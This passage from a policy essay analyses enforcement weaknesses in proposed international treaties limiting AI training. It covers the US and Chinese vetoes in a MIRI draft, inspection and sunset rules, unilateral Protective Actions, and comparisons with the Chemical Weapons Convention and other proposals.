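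The two leading members could therefore protect their business partners much as permanent members of the Security Council can. If an Emirati project built on Nvidia chips broke the limit, the United States could refuse to find a violation, and China could do the same for a project built on Huawei chips. Neither would have to recuse itself when its companies had a stake, or even when it was the one accused. They might also agree to overlook each other's breaches.

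The rule for surprise inspections has the same flaw, because both members must approve each one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The convention's rule is promising but untested, since no government requested such an inspection in its first 25 years.

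The draft also contains a sunset clause. In an emergency, such as a discovery that made dangerous models cheaper to build, the head of the technical staff could lower the limit on training at once. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. If the lower limit would close a profitable data center, the supplier's government could let the change lapse just by withholding its approval.

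Unlike the Security Council's rules, the draft would let any party with credible evidence take Protective Actions by itself if the two leading members disagreed. Except in an emergency, that party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The United States and China would each run their own verification and receive everything the technical staff learned, so neither could easily hide the evidence from the other. A commercial partner could block a joint response but could not guarantee that other parties wouldn't act against the program.

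That might deter a small country, but it is a dangerous way to get around a veto. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but the United States could block any finding against itself if it had carried out the strike. Scher and colleagues cite the December 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent, but it is a poor one, because UN inspectors did not return for almost four years. The draft requires a government taking a Protective Action to state publicly when it will stop. Oddly, it does not require the same of sanctions, even though vague exit terms did so much damage in Iraq.

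*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful about enforcement. It argues that if leaders understood that a race to superintelligence endangered everyone, the prospect of conflict might be enough to keep them to a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) agrees that nobody gains from a rogue machine but also recognizes that AI brings real benefits. A government that cared mainly about those benefits, or doubted the danger, would still have a reason to protect its companies.

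Other proposals would spread the decision more widely. Under Article III of an earlier treaty draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, all the parties would elect the Executive Council. Scholefield and colleagues would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause dangerous development. Many of these institutes belong to governments, which could pressure them to protect a national company. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest revoking a violator's license to use computing power, but whoever issued the license could decline to revoke it.

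| Proposal | Who would act on a breach | How a government could protect its business partner |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | The Security Council, after a report | Veto, if it is a permanent member |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together, or any party alone | Refuse consent, if it is one of the two |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A council elected by all parties | Win a seat and find allies |
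| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of AI safety institutes | Put pressure on its own institute |

Majority voting has worked against a permanent member's wishes before. Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect Syria over chemical weapons. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, over Russia's opposition. But the penalty was mild, and Syria's government easily survived it.

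Moving sanctions decisions out of the Security Council would thus take the veto away from Russia, France and Britain, but under the MIRI draft the United States and China, whose companies have the most AI business to lose, would each still have one. Requiring a member to step aside when its companies had a stake would not work in a council of two, because its rival would then decide alone. The draft allows the council to add members, which would make such a rule possible, but Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the number small so that the agreement can respond quickly.
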